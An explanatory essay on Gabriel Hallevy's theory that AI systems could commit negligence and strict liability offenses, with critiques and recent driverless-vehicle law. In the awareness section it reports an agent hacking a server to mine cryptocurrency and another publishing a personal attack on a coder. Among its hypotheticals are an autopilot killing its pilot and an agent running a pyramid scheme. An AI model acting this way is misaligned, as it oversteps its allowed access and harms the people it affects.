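# Gabriel Hallevy on negligence and strict liability offenses committed by AI systems

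## What is Hallevy's theory, and what does it require of an AI offender?

Gabriel Hallevy, a professor of criminal law at Ono Academic College in Israel, argues that courts could convict an artificial intelligence (AI) system of a crime under the criminal law that most countries already have. His fullest statement of the theory is the book *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015), which covers three levels of fault, from highest to lowest: general intent, negligence and strict liability. One would expect accidents, such as an unmanned vehicle crashing or a surgical system making an error, to fall under the lower two. Hallevy defines both by what they lack compared with general intent, so an account of them has to begin with ordinary criminal law and general intent.

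### The elements of a crime

An offense normally has a factual element (*actus reus*) and a fault element (*mens rea*). The factual element consists of the offender's conduct, its circumstances and, for some offenses, a result. The fault element concerns the offender's state of mind toward those facts.

In *The Matrix of Insanity in Modern Criminal Law*, a book about human offenders, Hallevy (2015) gives the example of a driver in a hurry who is stuck behind a slow truck. The driver crosses a continuous line to overtake it, and hits and kills a passing motorcyclist. Crossing the line is the conduct, the motorcyclist's presence is a circumstance, and the death is the result. These are the factual components of the offense. The driver's mental state about them determines which crime, if any, the driver committed.

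General intent requires the driver to be aware of the conduct, the circumstances, and the possibility that someone will die. Hallevy points out that nobody can be aware of the death itself, because it has not happened yet. It makes no difference whether the driver thinks the death likely or unlikely. Hallevy classes partial awareness of a fact as unawareness. When the offense includes a result, general intent also covers the driver's attitude toward that result. The driver may want the death (intent), may not care either way (indifference), or may not want it but still take an unreasonable risk (rashness), as the hurried driver in the example does. Indifference and rashness together make up recklessness.

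The driver is negligent if they never noticed the motorcyclist, although able to, and a reasonable person could and should have noticed. Under strict liability, the prosecution proves only the factual element, and the law presumes fault unless the defendant rebuts it. Hallevy counts strict liability as the lowest form of fault, whereas Australia's Attorney-General's Department, in its guide to the country's Criminal Code, treats it as an exception to the rule that the prosecution must prove fault.

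General intent is the default. A legislature that wants negligence or strict liability to suffice for an offense has to make that clear. A higher level also satisfies a lower one, so a prosecutor who charges a negligence offense can establish the mental element by proving that the defendant was fully aware.

Hallevy uses the term "general intent" more broadly than common lawyers do. The lawyer Norm Pattis, reviewing Hallevy's 2015 AI book in *AI and the Criminal Law*, lists specific intent, general intent, recklessness and negligence as separate levels of culpability. In Hallevy's scheme, the first three fall under general intent. The rash driver therefore has general intent in Hallevy's sense, despite wanting nobody dead.

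### From the 2010 articles to the 2015 book

Hallevy began with several articles in 2010. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, in the Akron Intellectual Property Journal, introduced the three models of liability that he has used ever since. In a companion piece, *I, Robot – I, Criminal*, he begins by noting that robots were no different from screwdrivers, cars or telephones as long as people used them as mere tools, and asks which laws or ethics should govern them once they are more than that.

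His first book on the subject, *When Robots Kill* (2013), was written for a wider public and covered only physical robots that commit homicide. According to the preface of the 2015 book, some readers then asked for a full academic treatment, so Hallevy extended the theory to all types of offense and all advanced AI systems, including ones that engineers had only planned. He also added cases where the system is an accomplice or a mere instrument. He restated the theory in 2019, in *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles*, and a conference chapter of the same title followed in 2024. The three models there are the same as in 2010, in the same order, and he still places them within the current definitions of criminal law.

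Hallevy is less enthusiastic about convicting machines than this record might suggest. In the 2015 preface, he writes that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on technological systems, "at least yet", but that if the basic definitions of criminal law stay as they are, "this odd consequence is inevitable". Because his thesis is conditional, a reader who finds the conviction of a machine absurd could accept his whole argument and conclude that legislatures should rewrite the definitions. Objections such as the pointlessness of punishing software are reasons to change the law, but they do not refute his claim about what the law now implies. To refute that claim, a critic would have to show that the existing definitions already exclude machines, or that machines cannot meet them.

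### The central argument

Hallevy's premise is that criminal liability depends only on meeting the requirements of an offense. In the book on insanity, he writes that modern criminal law does not require an offender to be immoral or evil. He concludes that a court may not demand any other mental quality if an offense requires only awareness, and that "awareness" has the meaning criminal law gives it, whatever psychologists, philosophers or theologians mean by the word. A chapter of the AI book, *Basic Requirements of Modern Criminal Liability* (2015), notes that people associate the word "criminal" with evil, although the criminal law also covers behavior that most of them would not call evil.

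Alice Giannini's *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a doctoral dissertation that examines the 2015 book closely, reports that Hallevy asks only whether a machine's relevant abilities match the requirements of criminal law. The machine need not have every human skill. An entity that meets every element is an offender unless it has a defense. *Negative Fault Elements and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, another chapter of the 2015 book, explains that defenses such as insanity and self-defense are the negative side of fault because they concern what should not have been in the offender's mind.

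Hallevy's precedent is the corporation, which courts convict even though it is not human. The footnotes to *Basic Requirements of Modern Criminal Liability* trace the practice from an English case of 1635, through nineteenth-century prosecutions of railway companies, to a 1988 US case against the Allegheny Bottling Company. Hallevy went further in the Akron article, where he saw "no substantive legal difference" between the criminal liability of corporations and that of AI entities.

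The precedent of corporate liability establishes that an offender in law need not be human, but it is weaker evidence that an AI system can be an offender. A corporation acts through people, so a court can determine what the company did or knew by looking at what those people did and knew. Giannini describes corporations as proxies for humans and suggests that AI systems are neither humans nor proxies for them. She also cites Ying Hu, a legal scholar who favors criminal liability for some robots but complains that Hallevy seems to think the step from corporations to robots needs little justification. Giannini finds Hallevy more moderate at times in his 2015 book, where he takes the elements of liability one at a time and asks whether an AI system can fulfill each. This argument is better because it could succeed even if the comparison with corporations failed.

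In Hallevy's view, an AI system can easily satisfy the factual element of an offense. He counts any outward physical performance as an act, whoever or whatever performs it, so even very simple machines can act. Many criminal lawyers hold instead that an act must be a willed bodily movement, which would require a mind behind every act. Hallevy dismisses this as a "mongrel requirement" from the past. To decide whether conduct caused a result, he applies the "but for" test, which asks whether the result would have happened without the conduct. As Giannini notes, Hallevy's view of the act is far from the dominant one in Western criminal law. A court that kept the traditional view would have to decide whether a machine can will anything before it reached the question of fault, and it would have to do so even for a strict liability offense.

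If one grants him the point, liability depends on the fault element. In *Can Androids Plead Automatism?*, a review of *When Robots Kill*, Charney observes that Hallevy reserves criminal liability for what he calls "strong AI" but never clearly sets out the minimum abilities a system needs to qualify. Her account does suggest one minimum, because even negligence and strict liability offenses require an offender that is *capable* of awareness, although nobody has to prove that it was in fact aware. A thermostat could not be negligent, for example, because it lacks that capacity. Hallevy's idea of awareness therefore matters at all three levels of fault.

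### How an AI system could have general intent

Hallevy divides awareness into two steps. The offender absorbs factual data through the senses, then forms a general picture from the data and is able to use it. Ahern (2015), in *International criminal law and autonomous weapons*, quotes an earlier version in which Hallevy defined knowledge as "the sensory reception of factual data and the understanding of that data", citing William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) and Hermann von Helmholtz's *The Facts of Perception* (1878). The 2024 chapter still cites both works and treats knowledge and awareness as identical. Under the earlier definition, a court could spend years deciding whether a program understands anything. The two-step wording is easier to apply to a machine because an engineer can testify about whether the program combines its inputs into a picture of its surroundings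 and acts on that picture.

Hallevy illustrates the awareness requirement with a robot guard. The robot scans its surroundings, asks for identification when it detects a movement or sound, and checks the answer against its memory. A human guard does much the same with an intruder's face, voice and reply, but the robot can gather and analyze far more data and does not fall asleep. According to Giannini, Hallevy concludes that AI systems can satisfy the requirement much better than humans.

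In the example, the robot and the human do the same job in the same order. This shows that the robot is aware only if awareness, for legal purposes, consists of doing that job, which a critic would deny. Giannini cites Ugo Pagallo and Woodrow Barfield, who regard Hallevy's position as a humanization of AI systems. The robot's vigilance is a separate matter. If awareness of a fact is all or nothing, a guard that never sleeps is no more aware of an intruder than a person looking straight at him, though it will miss fewer intruders. Vigilance has little to do with whether a machine can be aware, but it may matter a good deal for negligence, which concerns the facts an offender missed.

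In her 2015 review, Charney raised a more practical doubt about whether the AI of the time was advanced enough to meet the legal standard of awareness and volition.

Intent seems harder for a machine to have than awareness, because it involves wanting something. Hallevy addresses this with a rule of evidence that courts already use for people. If someone acts with awareness and foresees a result as highly probable, the court may presume that the person intended it. He argues that courts need this substitute because will, unlike awareness, is not tied to reality, so a person may intend to become an elephant but cannot be aware of being one. An AI system can calculate that its action is very likely to produce a result, such as a win at chess or a human death, and choose to act on that calculation. The presumption then applies, and the system legally has intent.

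How much this proves depends on what the presumption is for. On one view, it helps a court infer the defendant's actual mental state. People who foresee a death as nearly certain and go ahead have usually accepted it, so the inference is fair for people. But it rests on experience of human minds, and nobody can assume without further evidence that it holds for a machine. On this view, Hallevy's use of the presumption leaves out the mental state it was supposed to help a court find. Another view is that legal intent never depended on the defendant's inner life. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that across contract, tort, corporate and criminal law, intent is a tool for allocating blame and managing risk, and that courts routinely infer or impute it. If so, Hallevy's use of the presumption is ordinary legal practice. Negligence and strict liability avoid this particular dispute,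 since neither requires any attitude toward the result.

### Three routes to liability

Hallevy distinguishes three ways a court could reach a conviction when an AI system is involved in an offense. They differ in who the offender is and what the offender planned.

Under *direct liability*, the AI system itself is the offender and meets every element of the offense. Typically, the system decides to commit the offense based on its own accumulated experience or calculation of probabilities.

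*Perpetration-through-another* makes a person, usually the programmer or the user, liable for an offense committed through the system. The law treats the system as an innocent instrument and its acts as the person's own.

*Probable consequence liability* makes a person liable for an offense they did not plan if it was a natural and probable result of their actions. Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* explains that courts in the United States have used the doctrine against accomplices when one member of a criminal scheme committed a further crime that the others had not planned.

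A court can also combine the routes, and an AI system can fill the role one would expect a human to have. Giannini gives the case of an AI system that programs a second system to break into a computer. The second system breaks in, then uses the access to steal the victim's identity and commit a series of frauds. The second system would be directly liable for what it did, and the first would be liable for the frauds as a probable consequence of the break-in.

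## When is an AI system negligent, on Hallevy's account?

Hallevy judges a machine's negligence by the same definition as the hurried driver's: it was unaware of a factual component although capable of awareness, and a reasonable person could and should have been aware. Giannini sets out the three questions that, in the 2015 book, a court would have to answer about an AI system:

- Was the system unaware of the factual component?
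- Does the system have the general capability to be aware of it?
- Could a reasonable person have been aware of it?

The last question omits the word "should" from the definition, under which negligence depends on what a reasonable person could *and should* have noticed. A doctor with unlimited time could notice almost anything in a patient's file, but failing to notice a risk is negligent only if the risk was serious enough to be worth looking for. Criminal codes often include a limit of this kind. The Model Penal Code, a template for many US state codes, requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk for both recklessness and negligence. *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) explains that the reckless person is aware of that risk and the negligent person is not. A court that relied on Hallevy's three questions would have to restore the "should" and decide whether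 the reasonable person is a human or another machine.

### Why a simple machine cannot be negligent

A thermostat cannot be negligent because it lacks the capacity for awareness, and the same may be true of more elaborate machines. A possible example is the Random Darknet Shopper, which Lagioia and Sartor (2019) discuss in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*. This bot made random purchases on the Deep Web, including illegal drugs. Hallevy's broad notion of an act would cover these purchases. But if the bot only picked items at random, it did not register what it was buying, so it could not recognize a drug and could not be negligent for failing to.

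On Hallevy's account, a machine too simple to be aware of a fact is also too simple to be negligent about it, even though negligence is a lower level of fault. Negligence doesn't require any attitude toward the result, however, so a system that models its surroundings well might be negligent even if nobody could describe it as wanting anything.

Hallevy expects the court to need a computer scientist to analyze the machine learning process that led to the mistaken decision. A machine learning system generalizes from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The expert would ask which examples the system learned from, what data it had at the time of the decision, and how it handles similar cases.

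Giannini and Kwik object that many deep neural networks are opaque even to their designers, and that methods for explaining them only partly help. This is less of a problem for Hallevy's test than it sounds, because his questions do not require a full explanation. An expert can learn a good deal about what a system is able to detect by running it on similar cases and changing one detail at a time. Opacity is a bigger problem when a court wants to know *why* the system missed something, which it often needs to know to blame a person.

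### The diagnostic system

Hallevy's example is a medical system that learned, by generalizing from individual cases, to diagnose certain diseases from a patient's symptoms. It gets one diagnosis wrong, and the patient receives the wrong treatment, gets worse and dies. Hallevy then stipulates that an analysis of the system's activity reveals negligence, and concludes that the system has met every element of negligent homicide.

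The stipulation leaves out the hard part, so some details help. Suppose the patient has a blood clot in the lung, but the system diagnoses pneumonia. The file mentions a swollen leg and a recent long flight, which both point toward a clot. The conduct is the diagnosis and the result is the death. Under the "but for" test, the prosecution must show that the patient would have lived without the system's error.

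The court then asks whether the system was unaware of the danger. If it had identified the clot and reported pneumonia anyway, the case would be one of general intent. This is harder to decide when a system works with probabilities. If it put pneumonia at 90 percent and a clot at 4 percent, the 4 percent looks like awareness, because general intent in Hallevy's sense covers an offender who knows that a death is possible, however unlikely. The charge would then move up from negligence to rashness. But Hallevy counts partial awareness as unawareness, and a number that the program computes and then discards may never become part of the picture it acts on. A court would need a rule for this, because otherwise a system that gives every disease some probability would never be wholly unaware of anything and could hardly ever be negligent.

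The expert would next ask whether the system was capable of reaching the right answer, and could test it on other patients with clots. If it usually finds them, it had the ability and failed to use it. If its training cases included no clots, it could not have reached the right answer and was not negligent. Any fault would then lie with whoever released it for use on such patients.

Many real cases would fall in between, such as a system that finds clots in older patients but misses them in younger ones. Hallevy's word "general" matters in these cases because, if the court asked whether the system could have recognized a clot in exactly this patient, the answer might always be no. The same program given the same input will often repeat the same mistake, so every error would then prove incapacity. The law has the same problem with people, who might also repeat a mistake if they were in exactly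 the same state, and it asks what they are able to do in general.

Finally, the court compares the system with a reasonable person. If that person is a careful doctor with the same file, they would probably have ordered another test because of the swollen leg and the flight, so the system is negligent. If most careful doctors would also have diagnosed pneumonia, the death was an accident.

Lagioia and Sartor compare two deaths caused by a medical robot. In one, the robot gives a drug according to existing protocols, and the patient dies of an allergy the robot didn't know about. In the other, the robot knows about the allergy and gives the drug in order to kill the patient, perhaps to save the cost of treatment. Negligence, on Hallevy's account, falls between these two cases. The robot would be negligent if the allergy was in the patient's record and the robot could read records but overlooked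 that entry.

### Can an AI system be aware of anything?

All this assumes that some machines have the capacity for awareness. Charney doubted that the AI of 2015 had awareness or volition. Only the doubt about awareness matters for negligence, and it is harder to defend now.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes AI agents that perceive, plan, reason, use software tools and pursue goals in changing environments with little supervision. An agent at the Chinese company Alibaba hacked a server during training to mine cryptocurrency, which its task did not require. Another wrote and published a personal attack on a coder who had rejected its code. Systems like these take in data, form a general picture and act on it, which is all Hallevy means by awareness.

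Krook nevertheless denies that an agent can be guilty of anything. He argues that an artificial entity has no mind and therefore no guilty mind, and he compares agents to psychopaths, who feel no guilt or remorse. The comparison barely weakens Hallevy's account of negligence, which depends on what the offender failed to notice. A human psychopath who runs a red light through inattention can be as negligent as anyone else. Krook's claim that agents have no mind is the more serious objection, and progress in AI cannot resolve it, because it concerns what "awareness" should mean.

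Lagioia and Sartor offer a defense on this point, arguing that both people and AI systems can have beliefs, intentions and awareness when described at an appropriate level of abstraction, a concept they take from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The level of abstraction determines which features a description includes. If it includes what an agent detects, predicts and does, but not whether the agent is made of neurons or computer chips, then a driver and a driving program can both be aware of a red light.

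Whether that is the right level for criminal law is open to dispute, but the case for it is stronger for negligence than for intent, because negligence concerns a mental state the offender did not have. When a court tries a driver who never noticed a motorcyclist, it asks whether the driver was able to see him, not what it was like to miss him.

Lagioia and Sartor, however, also require that a responsible agent be able to recognize reasons and respond to them. A diagnostic program that can detect clots but cannot take into account that missing one could kill somebody would pass Hallevy's test and fail theirs. Agents that can read a rule and change their plans accordingly come closer to passing both. Lagioia and Sartor also describe a legal system that treats an AI system's mental states as relevant but imposes duties and sanctions only on people. One can therefore accept that a machine was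 aware, or should have been, without accepting that a court should convict it.

### The careless programmer

After finding that the diagnostic system has committed negligent homicide, Hallevy asks whether the programmer is also liable. He sets aside the decisions to use the system and to follow its diagnosis, for which a doctor or hospital might be liable. The programmer's liability depends on the original programming. A programmer who built the system to kill patients would be guilty of murder, by perpetration-through-another. The programmer in the example had no such plan, and Hallevy writes that probable consequence liability "may be relevant" in that case.

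This is puzzling because Hallevy writes fifteen pages earlier that probable consequence liability deals with "unplanned developments of a planned delinquent event", and nobody in the diagnostic example planned a crime.

Hallevy's 2010 Akron article drew the boundary more widely. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam (2022) report in *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* that the article applied this route to two kinds of programmer. One programs a system to rob a bank, and the system kills someone who resists. That programmer is liable for the killing as if it were an offense of knowledge and intent, because planning a crime is dangerous in itself.

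The other kind of programmer is merely careless. Hallevy imagines an autopilot programmed to protect its mission, with no restriction on killing people. When the human pilot tries to turn back from a storm, the autopilot treats this as a threat to the mission and kills the pilot, perhaps by cutting off the air supply. The programmer is liable for the homicide, but only as a negligent offender.

Giannini reads the same article differently. She takes it to mean that a programmer who was negligent but planned no crime falls outside probable consequence liability, and that the ordinary standards for negligence offenses apply. Yet she later quotes the diagnostic example to illustrate probable consequence liability.

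The two passages in the book do not show whether Hallevy still held the wider view of 2010 or used the name loosely for ordinary negligence. It would be unwise to rely heavily on their exact wording. In *AI and the Criminal Law*, Pattis quotes one of the book's sentences with the comment "Huh?" and complains that Springer did not edit it.

The label makes little practical difference in the diagnostic case. On either reading, the prosecution must show that a reasonable programmer would have foreseen the harm, and the conviction is for a negligence offense. The label would matter more for the autopilot, which may have killed the pilot with general intent. If a court held the programmer liable for the system's own offense, it would convict a careless person of murder. The 2010 article avoids that result by limiting the careless programmer's liability to negligence, and the book would be clearer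 if it repeated that limit in the diagnostic example.

### When no human was negligent

The examples so far involve one programmer, but companies rarely build AI systems that way. Kim (2017) concludes in *Artificial intelligence and crime* that existing criminal law is poorly suited to AI. Giannini quotes his complaint that matching each line of code to an individual programmer would be a monumental task.

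Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam develop the point with a hypothetical self-driving car. A company with 2,000 programmers around the world writes the software and buys the hardware from a cheap manufacturer with a history of safety violations. The car kills an elderly widow. They argue that prosecutors could not trace the fault to particular programmers, and that the manufacturer would escape all three of Hallevy's models. Open-source software makes the problem worse, because outsiders can modify it.

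The complaint about hardware is weaker, because Hallevy's three models do not replace the ordinary law of negligence. A prosecutor can still charge a manufacturer that skimped on safety, and the preface to Hallevy's 2015 book lists manufacturers among those who may be liable. The complaint about large teams is harder to answer. Giannini and Kwik give the example of a crash caused by mischief among data labelers, a programmer's oversight, lazy quality control, a defective sensor and a board rushing to make a profit. Each of these people may have had no reason to expect that their own small failure would kill somebody. Legal systems developed corporate liability partly for such cases, and it may work better here than looking for one guilty programmer.

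A negligence charge can fail for lack of foreseeability even when there is only one suspect. Giannini and Kwik use the term "negligence failures" for cases in which the usual tests of risk-taking, foreseeability and awareness do not readily identify a liable human. They contrast a driver who sets out with defective brakes, and can easily imagine what will happen, with the owner of an automated car that glitches because of a reflection off a rooftop. The owner knows at most that something might go wrong, as with any machine. If that were enough for a conviction, negligence would amount to strict liability. Giannini and Kwik cite Hallevy's 2012 article on unmanned vehicles for the point that even a negligence charge fails if no reasonable person could have known of the danger.

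Much therefore depends on how specific the foresight has to be. A developer might have to foresee the death of a particular family, a collision with some pedestrian, or just some kind of malfunction. The more detail the law requires, the more often courts will acquit. There is also a perverse incentive to stay ignorant, since evidence to the House of Lords, quoted by Giannini and Kwik, says that people can deny liability more easily the less they know about what their system is doing.

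Krook finds a similar gap for AI agents. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to make a lot of money and later discovers that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user did not intend the crime and the developer did not foresee it, so Krook concludes that neither is liable. In each of five scenarios, he considers whether the user, the agent, the developer and a person hired by the agent would be liable. Liability is clear in only one of these twenty cases, where the user set out to commit a crime. In ten others it depends on proof of knowledge, intent or negligence, and in the remaining nine there is no liability.

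These numbers exaggerate the gap somewhat. Five of the nine are the agents themselves, whose liability Krook rules out from the start. A developer who did not foresee a crime may also still be negligent, since the test is what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. Each published incident of an agent breaking the law makes it harder to claim that the next was unforeseeable. Krook accepts that a developer might be negligent if internal tests revealed a danger and the company did nothing. The gap is wider where many agents from different companies interact, because the number of possible outcomes grows quickly.

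Lawmakers and courts could narrow the liability gap without convicting any machine. Abungu (2026) proposes that US courts relax the foreseeability requirement in civil negligence cases where autonomous agents injure people, especially when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty of care. Criminal courts have less room to do this, because that would mean punishing people for dangers they could not have foreseen. Singapore, France and the UK, which Giannini and Kwik compare, have enacted or proposed rules that change when humans are liable. These include immunity for some users and offenses for producers who mislead users about how a system works.

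Direct liability would cover some of the remaining cases because the court would judge the system on the information it had when it made the error. A programmer has to foresee a diagnostic error months before anyone has met the patient, while the system has the patient's symptoms. Giannini and Kwik mention an example from Andreas Matthias, who coined the term "responsibility gap", in which a robot pet learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the galloping. But if the robot could detect and avoid children, it could have detected this one, so it might be negligent on Hallevy's test even if its maker was not.

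Under the same test, an AI system would sometimes not be negligent. If the self-driving car hit the widow because a cheap sensor failed without warning, the software had no data with which to detect her. It was no more negligent than a driver who suddenly goes blind, and the prosecutor would have to pursue the company that made or chose the sensor instead.

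## How can an AI system commit a strict liability offense?

For a strict liability offense, a prosecutor does not have to prove even negligence. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, uses speeding, a familiar example of such an offense, to illustrate Hallevy's theory. Kingston writes that if a self-driving car breaks the speed limit, the law may well hold the program driving it criminally liable.

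### Why legislatures create these offenses

Legislatures mostly use strict liability for matters such as traffic, pollution and the sale of food, where violations are common, penalties are usually mild, and a defendant's state of mind is hard to prove. A police officer with a radar gun can show how fast a car was going, but not whether the driver had looked at the speedometer. Strict liability is also supposed to make people more careful, since they know that ignorance will not excuse them. As early as 1846, an English court held a dealer guilty of possessing adulterated tobacco although he did not know it was adulterated.

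Under strict liability, courts sometimes convict people who did nothing wrong. Wong, in *Justifications for Imposing Strict and Absolute Criminal Liability*, considers strict liability unfair on its face, but accepts that a legislature can sometimes justify relieving the prosecution of the need to prove a guilty mind. Wong prefers a compromise, the "halfway house" defense. Cato (1981), in *Strict Liability and the Half-Way House*, places it between offenses that require proof of intent and absolute liability, under which the prohibited act alone establishes guilt. Under this defense, defendants can escape conviction only by proving on the balance of probabilities that they were not at fault. The Supreme Court of Canada adopted this position in 1978, in a pollution case against the city of Sault Ste. Marie, and held that a defendant could succeed by proving that it took all reasonable care.

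Hallevy treats strict liability as a presumption of fault that the defendant can rebut, which places it between absolute liability and offenses that require proof of fault. Absolute liability does not depend on fault, so it would not fit on his scale of fault. This complicates Kingston's example, because many speeding laws are close to absolute, and a driver who trusted a faulty speedometer has usually still committed the offense. Under such a law, the car's lawyers would have almost nothing to argue. The example is more useful if the car is driving somewhere that allows defendants to rebut the presumption of fault.

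### The speeding car

Suppose a driverless car is doing 29 miles per hour on a road where the limit is normally 30, but a temporary sign has lowered it to 20 because of roadworks. The prosecution proves the car's speed, the limit, and that the system was driving. Unlike in a negligence case, it does not have to call a computer scientist to explain the mistake.

The defense must then prove that the system was not at fault, which on Hallevy's scale means that it was neither aware nor negligent. If the software read the sign correctly and kept its speed anyway, it was aware of the limit and has no defense. If the camera recorded the sign but the software took it for an advertisement, the defense must show that a reasonable driver could have made the same mistake. The defense is strongest if a parked truck hid the sign and the roadworks were not yet on any map, because the system then had no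 data from which to learn the new limit.

Even then, the prosecutor could reply that a careful system would have been better prepared. Kingston, writing about civil negligence, cites Gerstner's list of ways an AI system could breach a duty of care, including errors the developer could have detected, inadequate or outdated knowledge, and faulty input from the user. The defense could present evidence on each point, such as test results for temporary signs, the date of the last map update, or a record of the settings the user chose.

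Official approval of the car might not be enough to show reasonable care. Kingston cites *Kociemba v. Searle*, in which a US court found a drug manufacturer liable for failing to warn about a risk, even though the Food and Drug Administration had approved the product as safe and effective. That was a civil case, but a criminal court could reason the same way.

The list mixes measures that the system takes with measures that its maker takes. The car can slow down when it detects traffic cones, but testing and map updates are up to the company. If the company supplied maps that were six months old, the system may still have done everything it could. A court that tried the two separately could acquit the system and convict the company. If the court counted the company's failures against the system, it would convict the system for something the system could not have changed.

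The defense might also blame somebody else. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, lists a hacker among the possible offenders when an autonomous car has an accident, and Kingston describes successful defenses of this type by people accused of computer crimes. In one British case, a teenager accused of attacking another computer said that a Trojan, a hidden malicious program, had carried out the attack and then erased itself. The jury could not rule this out. The teenager only had to raise a reasonable doubt, but under the halfway house the car's lawyers would have to show that a hack was more likely than not, and a virus that left no trace would give them little evidence.

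This difference in the burden of proof can determine the verdict when the evidence is poor. Suppose the car's log is missing and the court thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a truck hid the sign and the system was blameless. That is far more than a reasonable doubt, so the court must acquit on a negligence charge. But it must convict on a strict liability charge, because the defense has to show that the system was more likely than not blameless. The opacity of AI systems, which makes negligence harder for the prosecution to prove, therefore makes it harder for the defense to rebut strict liability.

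A human driver who has lost the evidence is in the same position, but can at least testify and choose a lawyer. The car depends on its manufacturer, which holds the logs and might rather see the software convicted than have its own testing investigated. A court that took the machine's defense seriously would need to appoint someone independent to conduct it.

### Why the car must be capable of awareness

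Cruise control can break a speed limit just as a driverless car can. If someone sets an older car to hold 29 miles per hour, its speed control will maintain that speed past a temporary sign with a lower limit. Kingston considers a computer system artificially intelligent if it recognizes a situation and acts on a rule of the form "if this, then do that". A computerized cruise control could meet that definition, and a court could convict it if conduct were all that mattered.

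Hallevy avoids this result because, as Charney reports, he requires an offender to be capable of awareness even for a strict liability offense. The prosecution need not prove awareness, but the requirement that the offender be capable of it follows from treating strict liability as a presumption of fault. It makes little sense to presume that something was aware or negligent if it could never be either. Similarly, in Kingston's account of perpetration-through-another, a child, an animal or a person without mental capacity is an innocent agent even for a strict liability offense.

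This leaves open who has to prove the capacity. Courts presume that adult defendants have it, which is reasonable because nearly all of them do. Most machines do not, so it would be more sensible to make the prosecution prove it. The computer scientist would then have to testify after all, and the trial would lose some of the simplicity that strict liability was meant to provide. This might be tolerable for cars, because a finding about one version of the software would apply to every car that runs it.

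The three levels of fault then compare as follows, leaving aside general defenses such as self-defense.

| | General intent | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is proved, and by whom** | The prosecution proves the factual element, awareness of it and, if the offense includes a result, an attitude toward that result | The prosecution proves the factual element and that the defendant failed to notice what a reasonable person could and should have noticed | The prosecution proves the factual element; the defendant must disprove fault |
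| **Capacity needed** | Awareness and, if the offense includes a result, the ability to have an attitude toward it | Awareness | Awareness |
| **What defeats the charge** | Reasonable doubt about awareness or the required attitude | Incapacity, or reasonable doubt about whether a reasonable person would have noticed | Incapacity, or proof by the defendant that it was neither aware nor negligent |

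### The programmer and the user

Hallevy considers direct, indirect and combined liability for strict liability offenses, as he does for the two higher levels. In the simplest case of indirect liability, a programmer makes the car ignore speed limits to shorten trips, and so commits the offense through the car. A user who switches on a mode they know will break the limit also does.

A car capable of awareness is less clearly an innocent instrument. If it read the speed limit sign and obeyed an instruction to speed, it knew as much about the offense as the person who gave the instruction. A court that followed Hallevy might therefore convict both.

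Most programmers whose cars speed will not have intended it. Kingston suggests that users or, more probably, programmers might be liable if they *knew* that an offense was a natural, probable consequence of their program or its use. As with negligence, the knowledge would have to be fairly specific, because every programmer knows that some cars will speed. A programmer would need a defense of reasonable care at least as much as the car would.

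A passenger who only types in a destination has not done what the law prohibits, which is to *drive* too fast. If the system only assists and requires a human to watch the road, the human is still the driver and commits the offense. Who was driving may well decide the case, because a strict liability trial leaves little else to dispute.

### The law on driverless vehicles in 2026

Legislatures have begun to assign responsibility for what AI systems do to companies instead of machines. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how an approved vehicle drives itself. The person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for how the car drives while the self-driving feature is in control, but remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance. If approved cars keep speeding,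 the regulator can fine the company or withdraw its authorization. The government is bringing the Act into force in stages and planned to finish in the second half of 2027.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no human driver. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, an officer can instead send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the manufacturer must report to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice serves to alert the department, which licenses the fleet, that the software may be faulty, and is not a criminal charge.

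Both laws are consistent with Hallevy's argument, which is only that machines are liable if legislatures leave the old definitions unchanged. In the UK, Parliament decided who should be responsible for a self-driving car before any court had to consider whether the car could be guilty. The two laws suggest that lawmakers can deal with a speeding car without asking what its software was aware of.

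### What would punishing the car achieve?

In the 2015 book, Hallevy considers how courts could adapt the death penalty, imprisonment, probation, public service and fines to AI systems. His 2010 Akron article had already proposed equivalents for several of these. Deleting the software would correspond to execution, and a system without money could work off a fine.

According to Giannini, Hallevy finds retribution and deterrence useless for machines, although they may still be worthwhile for any humans who took part in the offense. The remaining purposes of punishment are rehabilitation and incapacitation. Rehabilitation would refine the system's machine learning so that it makes better decisions. Incapacitation is a last resort for systems that have proved unable to change through learning. The speeding car would get more training on temporary signs, and if it kept missing them, the court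 would take it off the road.

These remedies make sense, but they fit badly with strict liability. One of the main arguments for convicting without proof of fault is that the threat of conviction makes people more careful, and that argument does not apply to machines if they cannot be deterred. This is an inference from Hallevy's position on deterrence, not an objection taken from one of his critics, and it damages the case for strict liability more than the case for negligence. A court that finds negligence has found that the system missed something it could have noticed, which is a reason to order retraining. Under strict liability, a court may convict simply because nobody could find the log. Retraining a system that did nothing wrong could make it worse, for example by teaching it to brake whenever a truck is parked at the roadside.

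The main objection to strict liability is that convicting a blameless person is unfair to that person. This objection is weaker when the defendant is an AI system, such as a self-driving car. If the car has no interests, convicting it when it is blameless does not wrong it, although it may be unfair to an owner who then has to do without it.

Hallevy would most likely reply by comparing the car to a corporation. A corporation does not feel fear or shame either, yet courts fine corporations for strict liability offenses, and the fines work because people lose money and change how they run the business. A penalty on the car could have the same indirect effect on its maker. This works best if the court orders a whole version of the software off the road, because the company then loses the use of its entire fleet.

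The comparison is weaker for a single car, which, unlike a corporation, has no assets of its own and no managers who can change its policies. The cost would therefore fall on its owner, who probably did not write the software and cannot repair it. The reply also gives up much of what made direct liability distinctive, because the state can fine the manufacturer if the purpose is to put pressure on it.

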